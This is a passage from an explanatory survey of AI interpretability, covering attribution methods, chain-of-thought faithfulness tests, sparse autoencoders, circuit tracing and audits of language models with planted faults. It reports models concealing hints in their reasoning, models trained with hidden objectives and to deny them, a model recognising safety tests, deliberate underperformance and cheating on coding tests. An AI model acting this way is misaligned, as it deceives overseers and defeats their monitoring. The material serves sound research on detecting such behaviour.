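Since nobody has a correct explanation of a large neural network to compare others with, researchers can instead change the network in a way that should change the explanation, and see whether it does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced the model's output. In one test, they replaced the network's trained parameters with random numbers. In the other, they shuffled the labels on the training pictures and trained a new network, which could only memorize the shuffled labels.

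Plain gradients and GradCAM passed, because their maps changed substantially when the network's parameters were made random. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, because their maps hardly changed and looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines in an image without using the network. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The numbers behind its maps changed, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had been made random, so a person judging by eye could have mistaken the map for a real explanation.

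*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the test's outcome depends on the task. When pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. Passing is also only a minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a method can pass both tests and still be useless for the job at hand.

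Other explanation methods have also given misleading results on random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Standard statistics picked out parts of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper reports a similar result for a language model with random parameters. A small classifier trained on the model's internal values could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, although the language model had learned nothing. The paper recommends also running every explanation method on a randomized copy of the network, and counting only what goes beyond the random result.

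Methods also contradict one another. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often run into such conflicts. They also compared six methods on four data sets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely on which patches mattered, with a correlation of 0.90, but the correlation between two gradient methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, was 0.001. When Krishna and colleagues asked practitioners which of two conflicting explanations they would rely on, 86% of the answers amounted to either an arbitrary rule, such as using a favorite method, or "I don't know."

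Some of these conflicts arise because the methods measure different things. In Model B, a method that reports slopes would give the job 0.75 and SHAP would give it 0.375, and both would be right. An input with a steep slope can get almost no SHAP credit if the applicant's value is near the average. But a data scientist who doesn't know what each method measures will read the two results as answers to the same question.

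Recent studies suggest that the explanations contain real but limited information:

- *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) scored faithfulness on a scale where random explanations get about 0 and 1 is perfect. For models of Californian house prices, SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71. For wine quality, which the models predicted from 11 correlated chemical measurements, they scored only 0.29 and 0.31.
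- *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to features inside a language model, then altered each feature to see what happened. SHAP's credits had a correlation of 0.26 with how much a feature mattered but almost none with the direction of its effect.

The second result fits the theorem, because direction is what someone needs to know before changing an input.

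### Explanations in a language model's own words

A language model can explain its answer without LIME or SHAP, by writing a chain of thought before it answers. The model generates this text the same way as any other, and the text can leave out what determined the answer even though it reads like a record of the model's reasoning.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested whether a model's chain of thought leaves out something that influenced its answer. They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to a particular option. If the model switched to that option, the hint had probably changed its answer, so a faithful chain of thought should have mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in these tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

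Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. The share of hints that the models acknowledged ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models were not consistently better. The kind of hint made a big difference:

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged when followed |
|---|---|
| It had given this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favors this answer | 53.9% |
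| Hidden data about the question lists this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% |

Many users see only the final answer, and the hint rarely appears there. A rough keyword count found signs of it in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B referred to the hint in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers.

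Such percentages depend heavily on the method. Young found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints, nearly twice Anthropic's figure, perhaps because Young's hints were more explicit. The result also depends on which language model judges whether a chain of thought acknowledges the hint. Redwood Research, in *Hint Based CoT Faithfulness Evals Still Mostly Work*, had two Claude models judge the same DeepSeek-R1 transcripts. The older model's judgments gave a rate close to Anthropic's, while the newer model's gave a much higher one. Comparisons within a single study are therefore more reliable than comparisons between studies.

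Redwood, an AI safety research group, tested how thirty models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, respond to hints. Anthropic had reported that recent Claude models hardly used hints any more, which would make the test uninformative. Redwood found that every model still followed some incorrect hints. The GPT-5.6 models did so especially often and rarely mentioned it. However, only a summary of the newest models' reasoning is available, and it may omit a hint that the full reasoning mentioned.

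All thirty models also disclosed correct hints less often than incorrect ones. The typical gap was 34 percentage points, or 19 after Redwood removed questions that a model sometimes got right without help. A reader is unlikely to notice these omissions, because the answer is right and the argument for it looks sound.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for models that gave the same answer to contradictory questions. A model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, say yes again when the question is reversed, and give a plausible argument each time. Models trained to reason at length also did this, though less than others.

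Developers report that the newest models' reasoning has become harder to monitor. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models. GPT-6 Astra can also do many more tasks without writing out any reasoning. Google DeepMind calls Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its earlier models, though it says the reasoning is still legible and informative. These statements rest mainly on the companies' own tests, which outsiders can't easily repeat.

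An incomplete chain of thought can still help someone looking for misconduct. If a model writes that it plans to cheat, a monitor has good reason to investigate. OpenAI believes that if its monitoring system had been running, it would probably have caught its AI agents' unauthorized activity in an incident involving Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. But the hint tests show that a chain of thought with nothing suspicious in it is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

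### Is an approximation good enough?

Rudin argues that if an explanation matched the model in every case, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the black box. Any other explanation must be wrong in some cases. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, make a similar argument and add that users don't necessarily know which cases those are. Explanations also tend to be less accurate near the line between a yes and a no decision, where an applicant has most reason to ask for one.

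The inventors of these methods accept much of this. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it describes the whole model, and Lundberg and Lee define an explanation of a complex model as an interpretable approximation of it. The logical argument shows that the approximation is wrong somewhere, but not that it is wrong on the point a particular user cares about. It also doesn't explain the problem with Models A and B, where SHAP's figures were correct and the danger was in what a reader might infer from them.

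Defenders say that an explanation should be judged by its purpose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers state in advance which questions an explanation must answer, what form it may take and how they will measure its errors. Approximate explanations are most clearly useful for debugging. Among the critics, Afroogh and colleagues count this as a real benefit, and Günther and colleagues think their own negative results may matter little there. A developer who learns from LIME that a program relies on the word "Posting" can delete the word, run the program again and see whether the output changes, losing only a few minutes if LIME was wrong.

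A rejected loan applicant usually can't run the lender's model to check an explanation, so a mistaken one may lead them to spend months on the wrong problem. People can also deliberately make explanations misleading. LIME and SHAP fall short in the applicant's case by their defenders' own standard, because the applicant needs to know what would change the decision, and a list of how much each input contributed doesn't reliably show that.

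Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach, which is to decide exactly what the user needs to know and then run the model many times to find out. A lender could raise the income on an application, leave everything else unchanged and report the new decision. The report would be accurate for that change, even if nobody understood the model. It would not cover changes the lender didn't test, and in real life one change often brings another. An applicant who takes a better-paid job, for example, will also be new to their employer, which the model may count against them.

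## How much of a large neural network can researchers now understand?

Researchers have explained some of the individual computations in large neural networks in detail, but they still can't explain most of what such a network does. Running a model many times shows how its outputs respond to changes, but not what happens between input and output, which researchers with white-box access can examine directly. Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out what computations a trained network performs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues write that developers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, and that people do not understand how the resulting network works.

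### Why visible numbers are hard to read

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token. The activations change with the text, while the model's parameters stay the same. An obvious way to interpret the activations is to take one neuron, or unit of the network, and see which inputs give it a high value.

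Researchers could understand some individual neurons in early image networks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that researchers found a neuron that detected cars, partly by combining signals from neurons that detected wheels. Some neurons in language models were equally clear, but the vast majority responded to a jumble of unrelated words and concepts.

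The usual explanation is superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept corresponds to a combination of neurons instead of a single one. In this invented example, two neurons represent three concepts:

| Subject of the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 1 | 0 |
| Cooking | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Law | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To measure how strongly a concept is present, a later layer can multiply each neuron's value by the number in that concept's row, add the two products and turn any negative total into zero. For a text about cooking, the total is 1 for cooking and −0.5 for each of the others, so only cooking remains. If a text is about both music and cooking, adding their rows gives neuron values of 0.5 and 0.87, and each subject scores 0.5. But if all three subjects are present, the values cancel out and every score is zero. The arrangement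 works only if few concepts are present at once, which is true of most texts.

Someone who watched only neuron 1 would see it react to music, cooking and law, and couldn't make sense of it. Real networks have thousands of neurons in a layer, and Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. A company can publish its model's parameters, but it has no table like this one to publish.

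### Probes and steering

If researchers already have a concept in mind, they can search for the combination of neurons that goes with it. The standard tool is a probe, which they build as follows:

1. They collect texts and label each one according to whether it has some property, such as containing a false statement.
2. They run the network on every text and record its activations, h, at one layer.
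3. They fit a small model, usually a logistic regression, that predicts the label from the activations: p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).
4. They test its predictions on new texts.

The weights, w, show which combination of neurons is associated with the property. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a finding that a linear model of this kind could predict from a language model's activations whether its answer was correct. The language model's written statements of confidence gave almost no information about this. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told the careers organization 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he described as a simple and boring technique that works.

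A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. The "dead salmon" experiments showed that a probe can beat chance even on a network with random parameters.

Steering tests whether a combination of neurons affects the output. Researchers run the network on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as a cautious and a reckless reply, and subtract one set of activations from the other. This gives a steering vector, v. They then add a multiple of it to the activations while the network processes a new prompt:

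h → h + αv

The parameters stay the same. If the replies become more cautious, the vector is related to caution. Any large enough vector will disturb the output, so a fair test also includes random vectors of the same size.

### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and steering vectors find only what researchers thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder can find concepts that nobody named in advance. It is a small, separate network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a long list:

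f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each number in f measures how active one item, called a feature, is. Each column of W₂ holds the combination of neurons that belongs to that feature, and ĥ is the autoencoder's attempt to rebuild the original activations. Training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the autoencoder for using many features at once, since a sum of thousands of features would be as hard to interpret as the original neurons. Raising λ gives descriptions with fewer features that leave more out. Developers must keep the columns of W₂ at a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking f and enlarging W₂.

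A person or another language model labels a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Anthropic's researchers have found features for subtle ideas, such as genres of music that express discontent. They can also use features to steer the model. When they amplified one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

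If a model has a billion concepts, 30 million features cover about 3% of them. The list of features may also depend on how the autoencoder was trained. Barez and colleagues discuss features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when researchers repeat training from a different random start.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and was disappointed with the results. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from late 2025, the team writes that the reconstruction error shows no sign of disappearing. It had also predicted that probes built on a few readable features would handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly did not. The team still considers autoencoders powerful for discovering the unexpected, but for concepts that researchers can already name, it recommends collecting and studying examples.

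### Tracing a two-step answer

A list of features doesn't show how a network gets from a question to an answer. For that, researchers at Anthropic developed a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in detail. Language models of the usual kind, called transformers, alternate between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and layers of neurons that process the information at each token. The method works as follows:

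1. Researchers train a relative of the sparse autoencoder to predict what the neuron layers will output. As before, the training penalizes both errors and the use of many features.
2. They swap these features in for the neurons. The result is a replacement model that approximates the original.
3. For one particular prompt, they add correction terms so that the replacement's output matches the original's exactly. They also copy the original's attention patterns and hold them fixed.
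4. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one, by multiplying the feature's activity by the weight of the connection.
5. They draw the features and connections as a graph and remove the least important parts. This typically cuts the number of features and other nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the explanation.
6. They change some of the features in the original model, to see whether it reacts as the graph predicts.

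Nobody can interpret the corrections in step 3, but the replacement model depends heavily on them. Without them, the best replacement for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token as the original only 50% of the time on prompts where the original was right but not very sure.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one case, the model correctly completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it might have memorized a link between the two cities.

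In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated others that make the name of a capital city more likely. These and the Texas features together favored "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues then intervened in the original model:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress the Dallas features | The Texas features weaken, and the model names other state capitals |
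| Suppress the features that favor naming a capital | The Texas features hardly change, but the answer is no longer a capital |
| Suppress the Texas features and activate those for California | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The last result is the most convincing because, if the model had only memorized a link between Dallas and Austin, activating California should not have produced California's capital. But the graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route. A diagram showing only the two steps would be accurate but incomplete, even for such a simple answer.

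Most prompts are harder to explain. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. One reason is that the method takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show that information moved from one word to another, but not why. The graphs are also often huge, with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections left after the cuts in step 5, and a person has to group and label them.

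Researchers may not always need the replacement model. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that the network's own neurons describe its activity as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and they traced circuits through those neurons. Using the neurons would avoid the errors that a replacement introduces. The finding also suggests that researchers may have given up on single neurons too early, although a short list of neurons is useful only if people can tell what each one does.

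Outside researchers can do this work only on models whose parameters they can access. In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic announced free software for tracing circuits in open-weight models. Outsiders can't use it on Claude because they don't have Claude's parameters.

### Describing activations in words

Labeling features and reading graphs takes time, so researchers have begun to train language models to help interpret other models. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. Training one requires examples with known answers, which are hard to find for the questions that interest researchers most.

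In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by training two models together at Anthropic. One turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text. The other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone, and the pair scores higher the closer the result is to the original. Both models are first trained on ordinary summaries of the text that the target model was processing, after which they account for 30–40% of the variation in the activations. After full training, they account for 60–80%.

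A description could in principle score well for accurate reconstruction without being true or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested whether the descriptions match what the target model does. Lindsey and colleagues had found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", features for "rabbit" are active before the second line begins. The new tool's description of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, also mentioned a rabbit at this point. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and used the difference as a steering vector. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the steering succeeded only about half the time.

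This shows that some of what the descriptions say is real, but other parts are false. For a text about Korean historical records, the tool named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) points out that such false claims do not become rarer with more training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust general themes more than details, and they trust claims more when they recur over several neighboring tokens.

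When a tool describes a model's activations in words, researchers can check its claims about the input by reading the input, but its claims about what the model was "considering" are much harder to verify. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence that benchmarks for such tools can be solved from the conversation alone, without any activations, and that the tools' descriptions often reflect their own knowledge instead of the target model's. A good benchmark score therefore doesn't prove that a tool has read anything inside the model. These descriptions need the same tests of faithfulness as a chain of thought, since both are fluent text from a network that nobody fully understands.

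### Networks trained to be easier to read

Another approach is to train a network that is less tangled from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero, so each neuron had few connections.

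The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a quotation with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without hurting its performance, by freezing the unneeded parts at their average values. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

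The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron is active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the quoted text, an attention layer uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark. Across the tasks, the networks still performed well when the researchers froze everything outside the circuit, but badly when they removed only the circuit.

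Understanding a circuit also let researchers predict a mistake. To close a list in Python correctly, the model must determine whether the list is inside another list. It estimates this by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close the list incorrectly. Long lists did cause this error, both in that model and in ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction about untested inputs is better evidence of understanding than a plausible explanation of past outputs.

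In a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Bigger models improve both, but Gao and colleagues have found it difficult to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas leading language models have billions. They describe their models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most advanced systems. Interpreting each circuit took a researcher about a day, and they chose tasks that looked simple. Rudin found that readable models are often nearly as accurate as others on tables of data, but this does not carry over to language, at least with this method.

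Gao and colleagues also have preliminary results from training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. If this works at scale, the sparse model could help explain a system that people already use.

### Taking the decision away from the network

In some cases, people may not need to understand a language model if something simpler makes the decision. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (Leonelli, 2026) proposes a "Glassbox Framework" based on this idea for settings such as welfare offices and courts. Leonelli accepts Rudin's criticism of explanations added afterwards, but argues that a decision tree can't replace a language model where the evidence is letters, statements and other free text. In the framework, the language model reads the documents and a Bayesian network does the inference.

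A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table giving the probability of its values for every combination of values of the variables that point to it. Experts and officials would draw the diagram in advance, so this part of the system could be open and intelligible. In Leonelli's invented example, eligibility for a benefit depends on employment, income, residence and past contributions. The language model processes an application and reports that the applicant is clearly unemployed but may have a regular income. The network flags the conflict and sends the income evidence back to the language model for a second check. The model then finds no regular income, and the network calculates an 87% probability that the applicant is eligible. An applicant who disagrees could challenge a specific item, such as the record of contributions.

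The network treats the language model's output as uncertain evidence. Suppose that 10% of unemployed applicants have a regular income, which is odds of 1 to 9, and that the language model is four times as likely to report such an income when it exists as when it doesn't. If the model reports one, the odds rise to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%, so a single doubtful reading isn't enough to establish that the applicant has a regular income.

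Leonelli has not built the system and names three problems that remain unsolved:

- **Choosing the relevant variables.** A large network should consider only the variables that matter to a case, but the language model has to read the case before anyone knows which those are. If it misreads the case, the network might leave out the variable that would have exposed the mistake. Always including a core set, such as employment and income, reduces this risk.
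- **Turning text into probabilities.** A language model calculates probabilities for the next token. The Bayesian network needs figures like the "four times as likely" above, and there is no established way to derive one from the other.
- **Knowing when to stop.** If the network demands perfect consistency, it may send the language model back to the documents forever. If it demands too little, contradictions will reach the decision.

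Even a finished version would make only the inference a glass box, because the language model would remain a black box. If the model regularly missed a certain kind of evidence, the network would make valid inferences from false premises. Leonelli acknowledges this and warns that officials may give a wrong decision more weight because it comes with an orderly record.

### Complete or partial understanding

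Researchers disagree about how far this work can go. In his essay, Amodei compares the goal to an MRI scan that would reveal a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power. In April 2025 he said he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years, and that Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. He considered the work urgent mainly because AI may advance faster than interpretability. He thought systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for people to be totally ignorant of how such systems work.

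Later that year, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives several technical reasons besides the errors of sparse autoencoders. Concepts may be spread over many layers as well as many neurons. When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which makes experiments hard to interpret. Models now also reason in long chains and use outside tools, so the computation behind an action is far longer than the one that produced "Austin". The team sees no sign that networks built to be readable will become cheap enough for the most advanced models.

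The team now starts from a practical problem, tries the simplest method first and judges its work by measurable results. Its favorite example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved well in safety tests partly because it could recognize them as tests. When researchers used a vector from a single pair of prompts to steer against this recognition, the rate of bad behavior rose from 0% to about 8%. They did not need to understand the model in depth, and sparse autoencoders did no better than the vector.

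One reply to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories, and that demanding results within ten years steers people away from fundamental discoveries. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) objects to judging interpretability research by its effect on a chosen measure. The DeepMind team recognizes part of this danger, noting that a lie detector could score perfectly on a test by catching only models that write "I should lie now", and then miss strategic deception.

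The two sides are closer than the words "complete" and "partial" suggest. Amodei's scan would have to find most problems, which is possible without an account of every neuron. The main disagreement is over how reliable such a scan can become. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, Nanda responds to arguments like Amodei's, which he used to share, and doubts that interpretability can provide highly reliable safeguards. He now favors a portfolio of imperfect tools that each add some confidence. Combining tools helps most if they fail in different cases, and adds little if a deceptive model could defeat all of them in the same way.

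By late 2026, DeepMind and Anthropic were mostly producing partial tools. The DeepMind team's work that Engels shared in 2026 addresses practical questions, such as what causes a model to behave in a certain way. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in testing Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and checked their suggestions with other methods. Anthropic's 2027 target date has not yet arrived. Barez and colleagues list the "pragmatic" and "ambitious" approaches as two of six current directions in the field, and warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow.

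## Does looking inside a model reveal faults that outside testing misses?

Partial tools are still worth having if they help auditors find faults they would otherwise miss. To test this, researchers plant a known fault in a model and compare how often investigators find it with outside tests and with internal tools. Outside tests use only the model's inputs and outputs, while internal tools need its parameters or activations. Internal tools have helped in some of these comparisons, but in most, the best outside tests did at least as well.

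### The case for internal access

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who can only query a model will miss serious faults. A language model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. They are likely to overlook a fault that appears only in rare circumstances, such as a backdoor, a behavior that a particular trigger sets off. A developer who knows what the tests contain can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem.

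White-box access lets auditors calculate inputs that cause failures, study the model's activations, and train a copy of the model a little further to see whether a harmful ability that the developer tried to remove comes back. Casper and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model panders to users by changing its answers to suit conservatives or liberals. Outside tests can show that its answers were consistent in the conversations the auditor tried, but it might still pander in others. If a classifier trained on the activations can't distinguish conservative users from liberal ones, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander to them, even in untested conversations.

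This reasoning is good but not airtight, because a simple classifier can miss information that the network stores in a complicated form.

Casper and colleagues are right that a limited number of queries can reveal a fault but can't prove that there is none. Internal methods could provide such a proof only if researchers thoroughly understood the relevant computation, which they can't yet do for large models. For now, auditors use both approaches to look for faults.

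*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum an informative audit needs, because outside tests accurately show how the system behaves in practice. This is an advantage over looking inside the model, since a pattern in the activations that looks like bias harms nobody unless it changes what the model does.

### Audits of language models with planted faults

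In 2025, Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the automated scoring used to train it. Four teams who didn't know the objective then tried to find it. Three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three had the model's parameters and training data, while the fourth could only query the model.

The result fits Casper and colleagues' argument, but it is weak evidence that internal tools in particular help. Only four teams took part, and the successful ones received both the parameters and the data, so we can't tell from the score alone which of the two explains their success. The same people also can't repeat the exercise, because they now know the answer.

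Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, which can start fresh as often as needed. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, each with one of 14 planted behaviors. Some versions always flatter the user, some subtly favor Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. They also trained each version not to admit its behavior.

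The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behavior. The researchers made 16 runs for each model with each set of tools, or 896 runs per set. Some of the results were:

| Tools added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Outside: the model continues text that the investigator has begun | About 35% |
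| Outside: the same, but a second AI model writes many varied openings | 58.0% |
| Internal: steering the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

The five internal tools did best on an easier group of models, which had learned their behavior from documents describing it. They raised the average success rate on this group from 40.2% to 46.9%, but the best outside tool reached 86.6%. On comparable models that had learned from example conversations, the internal tools changed the average by less than one percentage point. On models trained more robustly against admitting the behavior, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points.

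These averages combine very different results for different behaviors. One group of models argued against AI regulation, but only when a user brought up specific legislation. The investigator identified this in 1 of 16 runs by chat alone, and in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed that features related to AI governance were active. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with each of two outside tools. No internal tool helped with the models that favored Anthropic's staff, but an outside tool helped by having the model write the user's side of a conversation. The imaginary users kept saying that they worked at Anthropic, which gave the investigator the idea of comparing how the model treated people from different companies.

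Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They trained models to use a secret, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. Internal tools consistently helped another AI model guess the secret, but the best outside methods helped more.

In both studies, the strongest outside testing methods make the model continue text in ways that an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. An auditor can use these methods without the model's parameters, but may still need the developer's permission.

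However, Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing exercise in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

### The tool-to-agent gap

A tool can produce the right evidence without helping the investigator who receives it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". They noticed it when some tools did not raise the investigator's success rate, even though their output looked informative on its own.

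One of their three explanations is that the investigator doesn't use the tool enough. In two-thirds of the runs where it could have the model continue a text, it never did. That is why the second AI model in the table, which wrote the openings automatically, made such a difference.

A noisy tool also wastes the investigator's time. Models steered toward honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have. The investigator pursued these false leads and dropped lines of questioning that would have worked, so it did worse than with no tool.

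The investigator may also fail to understand the evidence. Some of the models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue. But the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating.

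The gap between what a tool reveals and what the investigator concludes affects outside tools too. Summaries of test conversations clearly described one model growing more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the investigator mistook this for flattery. AuditBench therefore measures how well a particular investigator uses each tool. That investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, is a small model by late-2026 standards, and a more capable one might learn more from the same internal evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap may narrow as agents improve.

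### When the questioning is at fault

An internal tool may help an auditor find more faults because it reveals something invisible from outside, or because the auditor's questions were poor. Suppose an auditor finds a fault in 50% of models by asking questions, and in 60% by also using an internal tool. If asking each model to explain itself would have raised the figure to 70%, poor questioning was the problem. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed *Pando*, a set of 720 small language models, to separate these two explanations.

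There is a proven limit on how much an internal tool can improve predictions of a model's answers. Suppose an ideal investigator is predicting the model's answer to a new case and already has a record of its past answers and any explanation it gave. The tool can't raise the investigator's accuracy by more than the square root of half the information it adds about the new answer. If it adds 0.02 nats of information (the result of a fair coin toss is worth about 0.69), accuracy can rise by at most 10 percentage points. If everything the tool shows is already in the record, the gain is zero. A real investigator may still benefit from seeing the same information in a clearer form, but that doesn't mean the tool has revealed anything hidden.

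Each Pando model makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten listed facts. Its decisions follow a planted rule that uses between one and four of the facts. Zhong and colleagues trained some models to explain the true rule, some to give no explanation, and some to give a confident explanation based on facts that the rule ignores. An AI investigator saw ten decisions and had to predict 90 others. Guessing would be right about half the time. The investigator's accuracy was:

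| What the investigator received | Model explains truthfully | Model doesn't explain | Model explains falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 73.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| Also the model's explanation | 81.8% | 76.4% | 73.1% |
| Also relevance patching (internal) | 79.4% | 79.7% | 78.7% |
| Also sparse autoencoder features (internal) | 72.0% | 74.9% | 74.9% |
| Also circuit tracing (internal) | 70.7% | 73.3% | 75.5% |

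When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any internal tool. When they didn't, relevance patching and plain gradients, which both estimate how much each fact affected the output, raised accuracy by about 3 to 5 points. With only three example decisions instead of ten, relevance patching raised it by about 10 points. Internal access is most useful when the auditor has few example decisions and can't trust the model's account of itself. This is the situation that worries people most about deceptive models.

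Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues looked into why and found that most of the unsuccessful tools showed which facts the model was processing, whether or not those facts affected its decision. For example, a tool might show that the model had processed a car's color without showing whether the color affected the decision.

Even relevance patching had modest results. When the rule used four facts, every method's accuracy was between 57% and 61%. An AI agent assigned to build a better internal method gained only another 1 or 2 points after about 25 hours and 78 experiments.

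### A bias that the usual outside test missed

The best evidence for internal tools comes from an audit of ordinary open-weight models with no planted faults. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2026) tested whether language models treat people differently by gender or race in four simulated decisions. In one, a model rated 1,000 loan applicants as good or bad credit risks.

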